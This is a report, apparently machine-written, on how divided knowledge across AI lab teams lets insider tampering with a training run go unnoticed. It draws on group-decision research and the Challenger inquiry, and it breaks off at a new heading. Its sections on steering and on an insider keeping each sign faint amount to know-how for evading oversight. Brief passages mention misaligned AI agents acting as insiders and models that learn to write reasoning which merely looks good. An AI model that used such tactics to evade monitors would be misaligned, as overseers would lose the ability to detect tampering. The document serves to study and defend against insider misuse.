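# Fragmented knowledge among AI lab staff and the detection of insider misuse

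## Who does what in a frontier training run, and what counts as insider misuse?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches the most capable ones at the time. A small number of companies build such models, and each divides the work among many teams. Some people gather data, others run the computation that turns data into a model, and others test the result or decide whether to release it. Few of them follow a model from start to finish. This division of labour raises the question of whether one insider could steer the project towards private ends without colleagues noticing. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, from an intern to the chief executive.

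A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, code and settings. Suppose someone alters a run so that the finished model slightly favours one company's products whenever a user asks for advice. The data team sees one unfamiliar file among thousands. The infrastructure team sees a job that ran a few hours longer than planned. Whoever is watching the run sees a small kink in a curve, and the evaluation team sees a score move by about the usual amount. Safety testers come across two or three odd answers. The release team finds a setting that the documentation doesn't explain, and adds a plausible explanation. Six teams have now seen a trace of the change, and each has an innocent explanation that would usually be correct. Someone who saw all six observations together might well ask who made the change and why, but nobody has collected them. Knowledge is fragmented in this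 sense when the facts needed to recognise a problem are spread among people who do not combine them.

### The stages and the teams

Making a model starts with data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise an immense number of examples from across the internet, and write filters to remove duplicates and harmful content. The resulting dataset is too large for anyone to read in full, so the data team knows its contents mostly from samples and from how the filters behave.

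The pretraining team then feeds the data to a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Anyone who has a copy of the final weights effectively has the model. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a separate infrastructure team usually keeps the machines running. The system saves *checkpoints*, each a copy of the weights at one point in training. Teams also use checkpoints to pass their work on. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA released four checkpoints: the base model from pretraining, the model after further training, a compressed version of it, and an auxiliary model that helped to train it.

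That further training is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called a *reward*, which is used to adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. For much else, the score comes from a *grader*, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* defines as a language model that reads transcripts and produces scores that inform the reward. Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour and try to keep graders from scoring it, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research notes that graders accidentally had access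 to the chain of thought in some training of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. Post-training matters more for steering a model than its share of the computing would suggest, because this is where people specify how the model ought to behave.

An evaluation team tests the checkpoints for ability and dangerous behaviour, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter essay based partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, gives figures for Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training project at the research institute Ai2. Its team of more than 20 evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints in about four months, including hundreds from experimental runs. Tülu 3 tracked about ten target evaluations, while a frontier lab tracks hundreds. With so many results,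 odd ones are common, and people have to decide quickly which to investigate.

Release comes last, in two steps. Companies first use a new model internally for weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). During that period, almost everyone in a position to notice something wrong is an employee or a contractor. Public release then involves product, legal and security staff, and senior people make a decision.

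Interconnects calls the way leading laboratories draw the lines between these teams "a closely guarded secret". The machine learning researcher Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, has the impression that "semi-isolated teams" build many frontier models. The credits of *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) offer firmer evidence, listing contributors under 19 headings, from pretraining data to legal and compliance. Of the 24 people credited with infrastructure, only two appear under another heading, in both cases the one for work on a number format for the chips. One researcher, however, appears under seven headings, including leadership. Credits are not an organisation chart, and NVIDIA is more open about its models than most frontier developers, but the list suggests that a few people connect many parts of the project while large groups of specialists work on one part each. Whether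 anyone notices a strange change may therefore depend a good deal on whether those few people are looking, and on whether one of them made the change.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work at every stage. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an acknowledgement from within the industry that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, so an engineer's name on a change no longer guarantees that a person knows what it does. Some researchers, including Pistillo and colleagues, count misaligned AI agents as a new kind of insider. This report uses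 "insider" to mean a person, and it discusses agents because they reduce how much of the work people see.

### Knowledge divided by accident and on purpose

Some of this separation arises without anyone planning it. Pretraining consists of a few very large runs a year, so improvements have to wait for a place in the next one, whereas post-training can change almost continuously. Groups on such different schedules lose touch with each other. Interconnects advises labs to avoid information silos and keep the core modelling teams small, but also says that a large organisation can grow only where teams do not need to design things together, and that "organizational distance" is acceptable there. Reasoning teams, for instance, often work separately from the rest of post-training. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it *structural secrecy* when division of labour and hierarchy hide information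 without anyone intending it.

Other separation is a matter of policy. *Compartmentalisation* is the deliberate division of information so that each person sees only part of it. *Need-to-know* is the rule that a person gets information only if their task requires it, whatever their clearance. AI companies have reasons for both, since their methods are trade secrets and each additional person with access to the weights could copy them.

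Accidental separation and need-to-know look alike from the outside, since in both an engineer on one team does not know what another team is doing. But if the separation is accidental, a question about someone else's run is ordinary curiosity, and answering it usually just takes some time. Under need-to-know, the question may itself break a rule, and a colleague who declines to answer arouses no suspicion, because the rule requires them to decline. A company can fix accidental separation with better records or a weekly meeting, but undoing deliberate separation means giving up some of the protection it provides.

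### Theft, sabotage and steering

Insider misuse is the deliberate use of legitimate access against the organisation's rules or purpose. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, which includes former staff. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists violence, espionage, sabotage, theft and cyber acts as the forms of insider threat. For a company that trains AI models, three forms of misuse need to be distinguished.

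Theft means copying the weights, code or research and taking them elsewhere. It is the most familiar of the three kinds of misuse. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Sabotage means making the model worse or slowing its development. Steering means altering the model to serve someone's private ends while it still works for everyone else.

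Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make nearly the same distinctions using the vocabulary of information security. Theft violates confidentiality, the secrecy of the system, while sabotage and steering (their word is "subversion") violate integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with it. They grade subversion by sophistication, from a general political slant, through misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, to a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Usage is not settled, and Delaney and colleagues classify manipulation of a model's training as sabotage. They list separately the use of an unaltered internal model for something like a cyberattack. This is certainly misuse, but it raises different questions about who could have noticed, because the model itself is unchanged.

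Steering is the main subject here because the usual safeguards are designed to detect theft and sabotage. A thief has to move data out of the company, and security staff can monitor outgoing transfers. A saboteur leaves a model that performs badly. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record the model's error at each one, so a sudden degradation stands out against the expected curve, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. A steered model can be finished on schedule with the hoped-for scores and no data missing, so nothing prompts staff to investigate. Banerjee and Aarne expect real difficulty only where the unwanted behaviour stays dormant during testing. They consider a broad political slant fairly easy to find, since an evaluator need only ask the model many questions on sensitive topics. Someone would still have to think of testing for it.

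Misuse is also hard to define because companies legitimately shape their models' behaviour all the time, and an executive who wants a model to favour certain views may simply call this policy. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations. Concealment seems the most workable test. An instruction is policy, perhaps bad policy, if the people responsible for checking the model know about it and can object, but it is misuse if its success depends on their not knowing, whatever the rank of the person who gave it. The law offers limited help. Banerjee and Aarne believe that nobody has yet tested in court whether the US computer fraud statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company granted.

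### What a junior engineer, a research lead and an executive can each do

A junior engineer works directly on the code, the data or the running job, and so has considerable power over a small area. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites one reported case, in which an intern allegedly interfered with model training, as a sign that even the lowest-ranking insiders could threaten a model. Junior staff cannot overrule anyone, so if a reviewer rejects their change, it goes no further unless they can persuade someone above them. But few people watch them. Banerjee and Aarne remark that their actions are less visible within the organisation than an executive's.

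A senior research lead may write little code, but decides what goes into the run. Interconnects describes the people who make the final architecture and data decisions as a bottleneck that a company cannot fix by hiring. A lead can overrule the engineers below them, who often review the lead's own changes, but normally cannot overrule the security department or another lead's team. Research culture makes leads harder to check than their formal powers suggest, because they sometimes order technical choices that no experiment supports, and running these gambles ("yolo runs") well is a coveted skill. An instruction without a stated reason is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

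Executives have the least direct contact with the model and the widest authority. Pistillo and colleagues find that consequential decisions to proceed or stop still rest with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and others at this level. *Management override* is the use of rank to set aside a control that binds everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders often hold override authority over security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews of their own conduct. Executives have traditionally been limited by their need for engineers to carry out their instructions, since every engineer who does so is a possible witness. Agents that write most of the code weaken that limit somewhat.

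### The controls in outline

*Segregation of duties* splits a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or record it. In *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Research teams do not always separate duties this way. In the credits of *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, six of the 29 people listed under evaluation, safety and release also appear under post-training. This overlap is not sinister, and someone who has trained a model probably tests it more shrewdly, but it means that some of the people checking the model also helped build it.

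In a *cross-team review*, a change is examined by people outside the team that made it and outside that team's chain of command. Those reviewers could examine a *provenance record*, which is a tamper-resistant log of the data, code, settings and approvals that produced a model.

The *two-person rule* requires a second authorised person to approve an action or be present for it. In its simplest form, this can be any other authorised person. NIST's *dual authorization* is stricter and requires both people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. This is hard to meet in a training run, because a second engineer from the same team may understand the code but not know about the odd answers that the safety testers found, and a safety tester may be unable to read the code.

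## Why can a group miss what its members together know?

An engineer who can read the code and a tester who has seen the odd answers could, in principle, work out together what happened. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1980s, mostly with an experiment called the *hidden profile*. A group has to choose among several options. Each member knows some facts that everyone knows and a few that nobody else does. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the group can identify the best one only by combining the members' private facts. Most groups pick a poor option, although everyone wants the right answer and nobody is trying to hide anything.

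### The student president experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the original version with students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student body president, each with a profile of 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C had as many bad points as A but only four good ones. In some groups, every member read all three profiles. In the rest, each member read only ten of the 16 items about each candidate, which the experimenters had chosen to mislead. In one such setup, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, a different two for each person. Each student also saw all four of B's good points and only one of the bad. If all four students had shared their two good points about A, the group would have had all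 eight.

Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. The divided groups did poorly even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might know things they did not. In the version just described, discussion strengthened the error: 61% of students preferred B beforehand and 75% afterwards. All seven divided groups that chose A had at least two members who happened to favour it before discussion, which is discouraging for anyone who is alone in a suspicion.

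Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis also found a correlation of 0.56 between how much of its private information a group mentioned and the quality of its decision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.25 for how much the discussion focused on private information, so mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

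AI agents have shown the same weakness. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 tasks of this kind to groups of agents built on 15 language models. The groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts, and larger groups did worse than small ones. Those models are now well behind the best, but neither a model's size nor how well it reasoned on its own reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

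### Why the common facts win

Groups spend most of their time on information that their members already share, according to a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which Jarrett (2009) summarised for the British Psychological Society.

Chance is part of the explanation. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance, because any of them could mention it. Stasser and Titus included this advantage in their model of group discussion, along with people's tendency to remember and argue for whatever supports the option they already like.

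When someone does mention a fact that only they know, the group tends to respond coolly. Nobody else can confirm the fact, and the person who raised it may then not repeat it, according to the National Communication Association. Three experiments in Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman's *Mutual Enhancement* found that people rate each other more favourably for mentioning things they both already know. Members also repeat shared facts more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the group's failure to use what its members know to people not correcting for this repetition. A safety tester who mentions two odd answers to colleagues who have seen none faces all of these disadvantages.

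People also arrive with an opinion and judge new facts by it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave students partial information about three job candidates, let them form a preference, and then showed them everything. Many stuck with their first choice. By comparing these students with real groups, Faulmüller and colleagues estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members shared every fact. People may stick with their first choice partly because they examine unwelcome facts harder than welcome ones, and so find more wrong with them.

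Hearing other people's opinions early makes this worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved the problem when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. Face-to-face groups that discussed the facts before giving preferences succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 7% of the time for groups that gave preferences first. A release review that starts by asking each team whether it is happy to ship probably collects preferences too early.

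Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, attribute this failure more to faulty memory than to bias. They repeated the Stasser and Titus experiment and paid students for choosing well, but the groups still did worse than they would have by guessing. In a simpler second version, groups chose correctly 35% of the time, although the researchers calculated from how much people remembered that the rate should have been a little over 75%. Errors of recall accounted for most of the shortfall. Group members can correct each other's mistakes about a fact they have all read, but nobody can correct a mistake about a fact that only one person has read.

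When the students could take their written sheets into the discussion, nearly every group found the best candidate. This is encouraging for a company that keeps good records, but the result comes from only a dozen group decisions. The students also had a checklist of all 16 characteristics, so they could see what they were missing, and no such checklist exists for misuse.

Other kinds of help solve less of the problem. When Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, the groups shared information better and made better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarised the online chats of three-person groups, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model had none of the facts about the options. All three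 members chose the right option in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the model.

### Five weak signs

Groups in hidden-profile experiments know that they have a decision to make. Teams working on a training run often don't know that there is one, and each has to judge alone whether something it has seen is worth raising. A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensible teams could all stay silent.

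Suppose an insider misuses one project in 1,000, so the odds of misuse on any project start at 1 to 999. On one project, five teams each see a different sign, such as an unfamiliar file or a job that ran too long. Each sign is three times as likely if there is misuse as if there isn't. A team that knows only its own sign should multiply the odds by three, to 3 to 999, which makes the probability of misuse 3/1,002, or about 0.3%. If the signs are independent, a group that pools all five should multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which makes the probability 243/1,242, or about 20%.

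| Independent signs combined | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 19.6% |

Suppose that staff report a suspicion only if they think it is at least 5% likely to be correct. No team comes near 5%, so nobody reports, and none of the teams has made a mistake. Yet anyone who knew of all five signs would put the likelihood at about 20%. Even then, an innocent explanation is much more likely, so the combined evidence justifies asking questions but not making an accusation.

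Lowering the threshold for reporting would raise many false alarms. Suppose each sign turns up in 60% of misused projects and 20% of honest ones. If every team reported its sign, 67% of honest projects would generate at least one report, and whoever received the reports would soon stop taking them seriously. Having someone compare the teams' minor observations before anyone has to call them suspicions would raise fewer false alarms.

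That person would need the teams' observations, because their conclusions are of little use. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each leans towards guilty, so a vote would convict, even though together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. The five teams would make the opposite error, because five verdicts of "probably nothing" seem reassuring even when the observations behind them, taken together, are a reason to investigate.

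The 20% probability depends heavily on the signs being independent. If all five came from a single event, they are one sign that five teams saw, and the probability stays at about 0.3%. Much weaker dependence lowers the probability nearly as far. Suppose the overall rates stay at 60% and 20%, but one project in 100, honest or not, goes through a disruption, such as a rushed move to new hardware, that produces all five signs at once. The probability of misuse given five signs then drops from about 20% to about 0.8%, because five signs now come far more often from disrupted honest projects than from misused ones.

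Teams that looked for a sign and didn't find one also provide evidence. At the same rates, each such result halves the odds of misuse. If the signs are again independent but five more teams looked and found nothing, the 20% also falls to about 0.8%. Someone who collects only the alarming observations will overestimate the danger, perhaps badly.

Han (2026) tested a similar problem in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* by giving groups of AI agents several reports that all repeated one misleading cue. Voting and debate did not remove the error, since every report shared it. A small model whose procedure checked each report against the original record beat a much larger model without that check by 68 percentage points.

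### How doubts get lost

Several ordinary habits keep the signs from reaching someone who could combine them. One is accepting the innocent explanation. In the invented example, a team that dismisses its sign is correct 997 times in 1,000, so experience reinforces the habit. Once the engineers have decided that a slow disk is the cause, they are also likely to examine evidence against it more sceptically than evidence for it, as the students did with their job candidates.

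Combining the signs may be nobody's job. Han's experiments isolate this difficulty by dealing 16 clue cards among AI agents that had to identify one answer out of 12. The group was right 26% of the time when the agents' cards covered only part of the evidence, and 100% of the time when the cards covered all of it and the decision-maker saw the combined table. A more capable model did not make up for missing cards. In human groups, Nicholson and colleagues list clarifying who knows what among the measures that improved decisions, while making the group accountable to an outside audience had no effect. Holding five teams jointly responsible for a release may therefore achieve less than giving each team a list of what the other four can see, though strict need-to-know rules can keep teams from getting even that list.

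Staff also leave out doubts when they summarize reports for their superiors, which is part of what Vaughan means by structural secrecy. For example, a tester might write that three answers looked odd but were probably noise. The tester's lead, condensing forty such notes, writes that the team found minor anomalies and considers them benign. People at the release meeting then hear that safety testing raised no significant concerns. Each summary is a fair account of the one below it, but nobody at the meeting could connect the odd answers to an unfamiliar file, because the first summary left the answers out.

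Finally, people who do notice something often assume that someone else has dealt with it. Darley and Latané (1968) demonstrated this with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. Each student heard another participant apparently have a seizure, though the voice was a recording. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who believed there was one other listener, and to 31% among those who believed there were four others. Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for this tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead.

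In a companion experiment by the same two psychologists, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two strangers who had been told to ignore it. The strangers' calm suggested that the smoke was harmless.

Effort can fall in the same way. *Social loafing* is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that it appears where members share responsibility and nobody can blame a failure on any one of them. Similarly, teams checking the same model may each check less thoroughly because they know the others are checking too.

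Diffusion of responsibility does more harm when the evidence is weak. An emergency needs only one person to act, and if five listeners each act independently with a probability of 31%, someone still goes for help about 84% of the time. In the invented example, four of the five teams have to speak before the combined probability passes 5%, assuming a silent team is treated as one that nobody asked. At least four teams speak 84% of the time if each does so with a probability of 85%, but only about 3% of the time if that probability is 31%. People will report an odd file at different rates than a seizure, but a company cannot assume that more witnesses make it safer.

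### From students to an AI company

Most of the hidden-profile evidence comes from small groups of students or paid strangers working on set tasks. Córdova and colleagues point out that their participants met once, over text, whereas standing teams make most real decisions. The experimenters also arrange the facts to mislead, so groups probably fail more often in these studies than in a typical meeting. Some of the tasks are difficult even for people who have all the facts. When Li and colleagues tested three of their tasks on people, only 60.4% of answers were right with full information, compared with 38.5% after groups had discussed divided information.

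There is less research on more experienced people. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons gave senior business executives a hiring decision and let them gather their own facts. The executives also mentioned common facts more than unique ones, though apparently for different reasons than laboratory groups did.

Staff at an AI company have some advantages over these groups. They have logs and old messages, which resemble the written sheets that helped Lightle's students so much, and they can take days over a question. But nobody has called them together or told them there is anything to find.

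The largest gap is that none of the human groups in these hidden-profile experiments had a member working against the others. If an insider knew how the company divides its work, the signs would no longer be spread among the teams by chance, which would change the calculation. The insider would also have good reason to keep each sign faint. If each sign is only 1.5 times as likely with misuse as without it, all five together raise the probability of misuse to less than 0.8%.

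The insider may also be the person colleagues would ask. If five teams separately ask the author of a change about it and each gets a reassuring answer, they may believe they have five confirmations when all five came from the same person. An insider who is a research lead or executive may also write the summary that goes to the release meeting.

When invalid records entered the common pool in Han's artificial puzzles, agents that only reasoned over the pool for longer got every case wrong, while a procedure that first checked each record against known rules got every case right. Such procedures lost their advantage when nobody could check the records. The results still suggest that a company should give more weight to a log that colleagues can inspect than to an explanation from whoever made the change.

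Insiders have only partial knowledge too. They cannot be sure what a tester on another team has noticed, or which old checkpoint someone will decide to examine. It is also hard for them to plan for a colleague who asks about a run out of curiosity. Need-to-know rules make this planning easier, because everyone, including the insider, then knows who is not supposed to ask.

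## What did the Challenger, 737 MAX and GM inquiries find about who knew what?

Unlike students choosing among invented candidates, engineers at NASA, Boeing and General Motors had years to work, formal reviews and extensive written records, and people's lives depended on the result. Yet in all three organisations, knowledge of a dangerous fault or change did not reach people who could have acted on it. Official inquiries later collected the memos and questioned the people involved, so the record of who knew what, and when, is unusually detailed.

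### Challenger and its seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the loss to a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters from stacked steel segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Putty and two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside.

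Thiokol had expected ignition pressure to close the joint, but a 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly, which loosened the rings when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and wrote two memos objecting, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

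Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in a shuttle booster joint in flight in 1981. By the end of 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. John Young, head of the astronaut office, later called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known.

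Cold made the O-rings more likely to leak. In January 1985, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far, and gas got past the first ring in both boosters. Thiokol noted the effect of cold in a detailed analysis it sent to Marshall on 8 February. By NASA's top-level review for the next flight, 13 days later, the analysis had been reduced to a single reference that called the damage "acceptable" and left out the cold.

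Thiokol's engineers then measured how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the surfaces around it moved apart. A ring in a real booster had to seal in a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a *launch constraint* (a formal flag on a safety problem) on the shuttle in July 1985, after inspectors found a joint whose first ring had never sealed. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's. Thiokol's witnesses testified that they had not known about it, although the company's own letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

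That record soon became misleading. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems on Marshall's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the proposal said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the idea, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed by mistake on 23 January, five days before the launch. A quality representative normally checked the list of open problems at each review, but the O-ring problem was no longer on the list at Challenger's review.

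### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the evening of 27 January, engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify his concern.

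Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Every site had been on mute during the break, so the NASA managers had not heard the engineers protest.

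The participants had also looked only at flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, a pattern appeared. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. The participants could have made this comparison without another team's secrets if they had treated the undamaged flights as evidence.

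NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors (Level IV) certified their own hardware to project managers at centres such as Marshall (Level III), who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II). Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at headquarters (Level I). Reinartz testified that he decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to Level II, although his deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich. He and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, but they discussed ice and the booster recovery ships. Mulloy considered the O-rings a Level III matter that the earlier call with Thiokol had settled.

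| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The history of damage, the cold tests and their own advice not to launch |
| Thiokol's managers | All of this, and that they had reversed the advice |
| Marshall's project managers (Level III) | The history of damage, the waived constraint, Thiokol's reversal, and that its senior representative at Kennedy still objected |
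| Marshall's director, outside the launch chain | That some people at Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold, and that everyone now agreed there was no problem |
| Programme manager (Level II) | Brief mentions of ring damage in review papers, but not the constraint or the dispute |
| Associate administrator (Level I) | Not the constraint or the dispute, although Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on ring damage in August 1985 |

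The launch director did not know about the dispute either and told the Commission he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Such statements are easy to make after a disaster, but the commissioners also thought it "highly unlikely" that officials who knew all the facts would have launched.

### Mistake, misconduct or an abuse of rank

The Commission blamed failures of communication and managers' conduct. It criticised Marshall for tending to keep serious problems to itself, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer, against their engineers' views.

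The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), a second official inquiry, disagreed with part of this, concluding that information about the faulty joint had reached every level of shuttle management. The committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the concerns raised the night before the launch, but thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by people who had the facts. It also criticized NASA for circulating too much information without marking what was important clearly enough for readers to find it. If the committee was right, circulating more information would not have helped much.

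The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying the Challenger disaster. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she chose it as an example of organisational misconduct, but concluded after going through the archive that the disaster resulted from a mistake instead. Several supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For instance, members of the Commission had assumed that waiving a launch constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document recording an exception after that review.

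Vaughan's explanation rests largely on what she calls the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept as normal something that should not happen under their own design. The O-rings were never meant to burn. When one did, engineers treated it as a warning, analysed it, and decided that the remaining margin made the risk acceptable. The shuttle flew safely, and the decision became the precedent for the next one. When more damage appeared, engineers analysed it again and widened the limit. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared many of these analyses themselves. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience.

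Vaughan argues that nobody stepped in because of structural secrecy, meaning that everyone in the shuttle programme knew about the damage but the organisation's structure hid how serious it was. This was partly because the evidence was summarised as it moved up. Engineers at the lowest review argued over thick packages of charts for a day, but the top review got only two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped. Safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious. The damage also looked less alarming to people who saw it one flight at a time, because several clean flights might follow a bad one. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine.

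Aldrich's testimony to the Commission shows that information about the joint could fail to reach him for ordinary reasons, without anyone hiding it. Marshall had not classified the erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so it never entered the log of anomalies that came to Aldrich's office. Marshall and headquarters discussed the joint in the summer of 1985 without involving him. Marshall also ordered new booster casings to test other joint designs, but that budget bypassed his office. Any of these three channels might have alerted him.

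Vaughan's argument that there was no misconduct is incomplete. According to the Commission, NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to Level II, and apparently nobody did. She also reads "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 memo as a routine technical category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. That reading fits poorly with the same memo's description of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

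The larger objection is that the engineers did speak and their managers overruled them. Thiokol's managers were in the room and had every fact the engineers had, so sharing more information would have changed little at that point. Boisjoly testified that no engineer there had spoken in favour of launching. In his view, Marshall's managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by making engineers show that the launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe. Lund said much the same. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan counters that, of the 15 working engineers, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch and left out those who favoured it.

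Both explanations seem right about different stages of the decision. Within Thiokol, people had the same facts, and rank decided the matter. Higher up, Aldrich and Moore had the authority to stop the launch but did not know about the dispute, because the managers who had just prevailed in it also had the power to decide what to pass on.

NASA repeated much of this 17 years later, even though the Challenger inquiry had made the earlier failure famous within the agency. A piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how engineers asked for satellite images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers turned them down. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to regard it as an acceptable risk.

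### A flight control that grew

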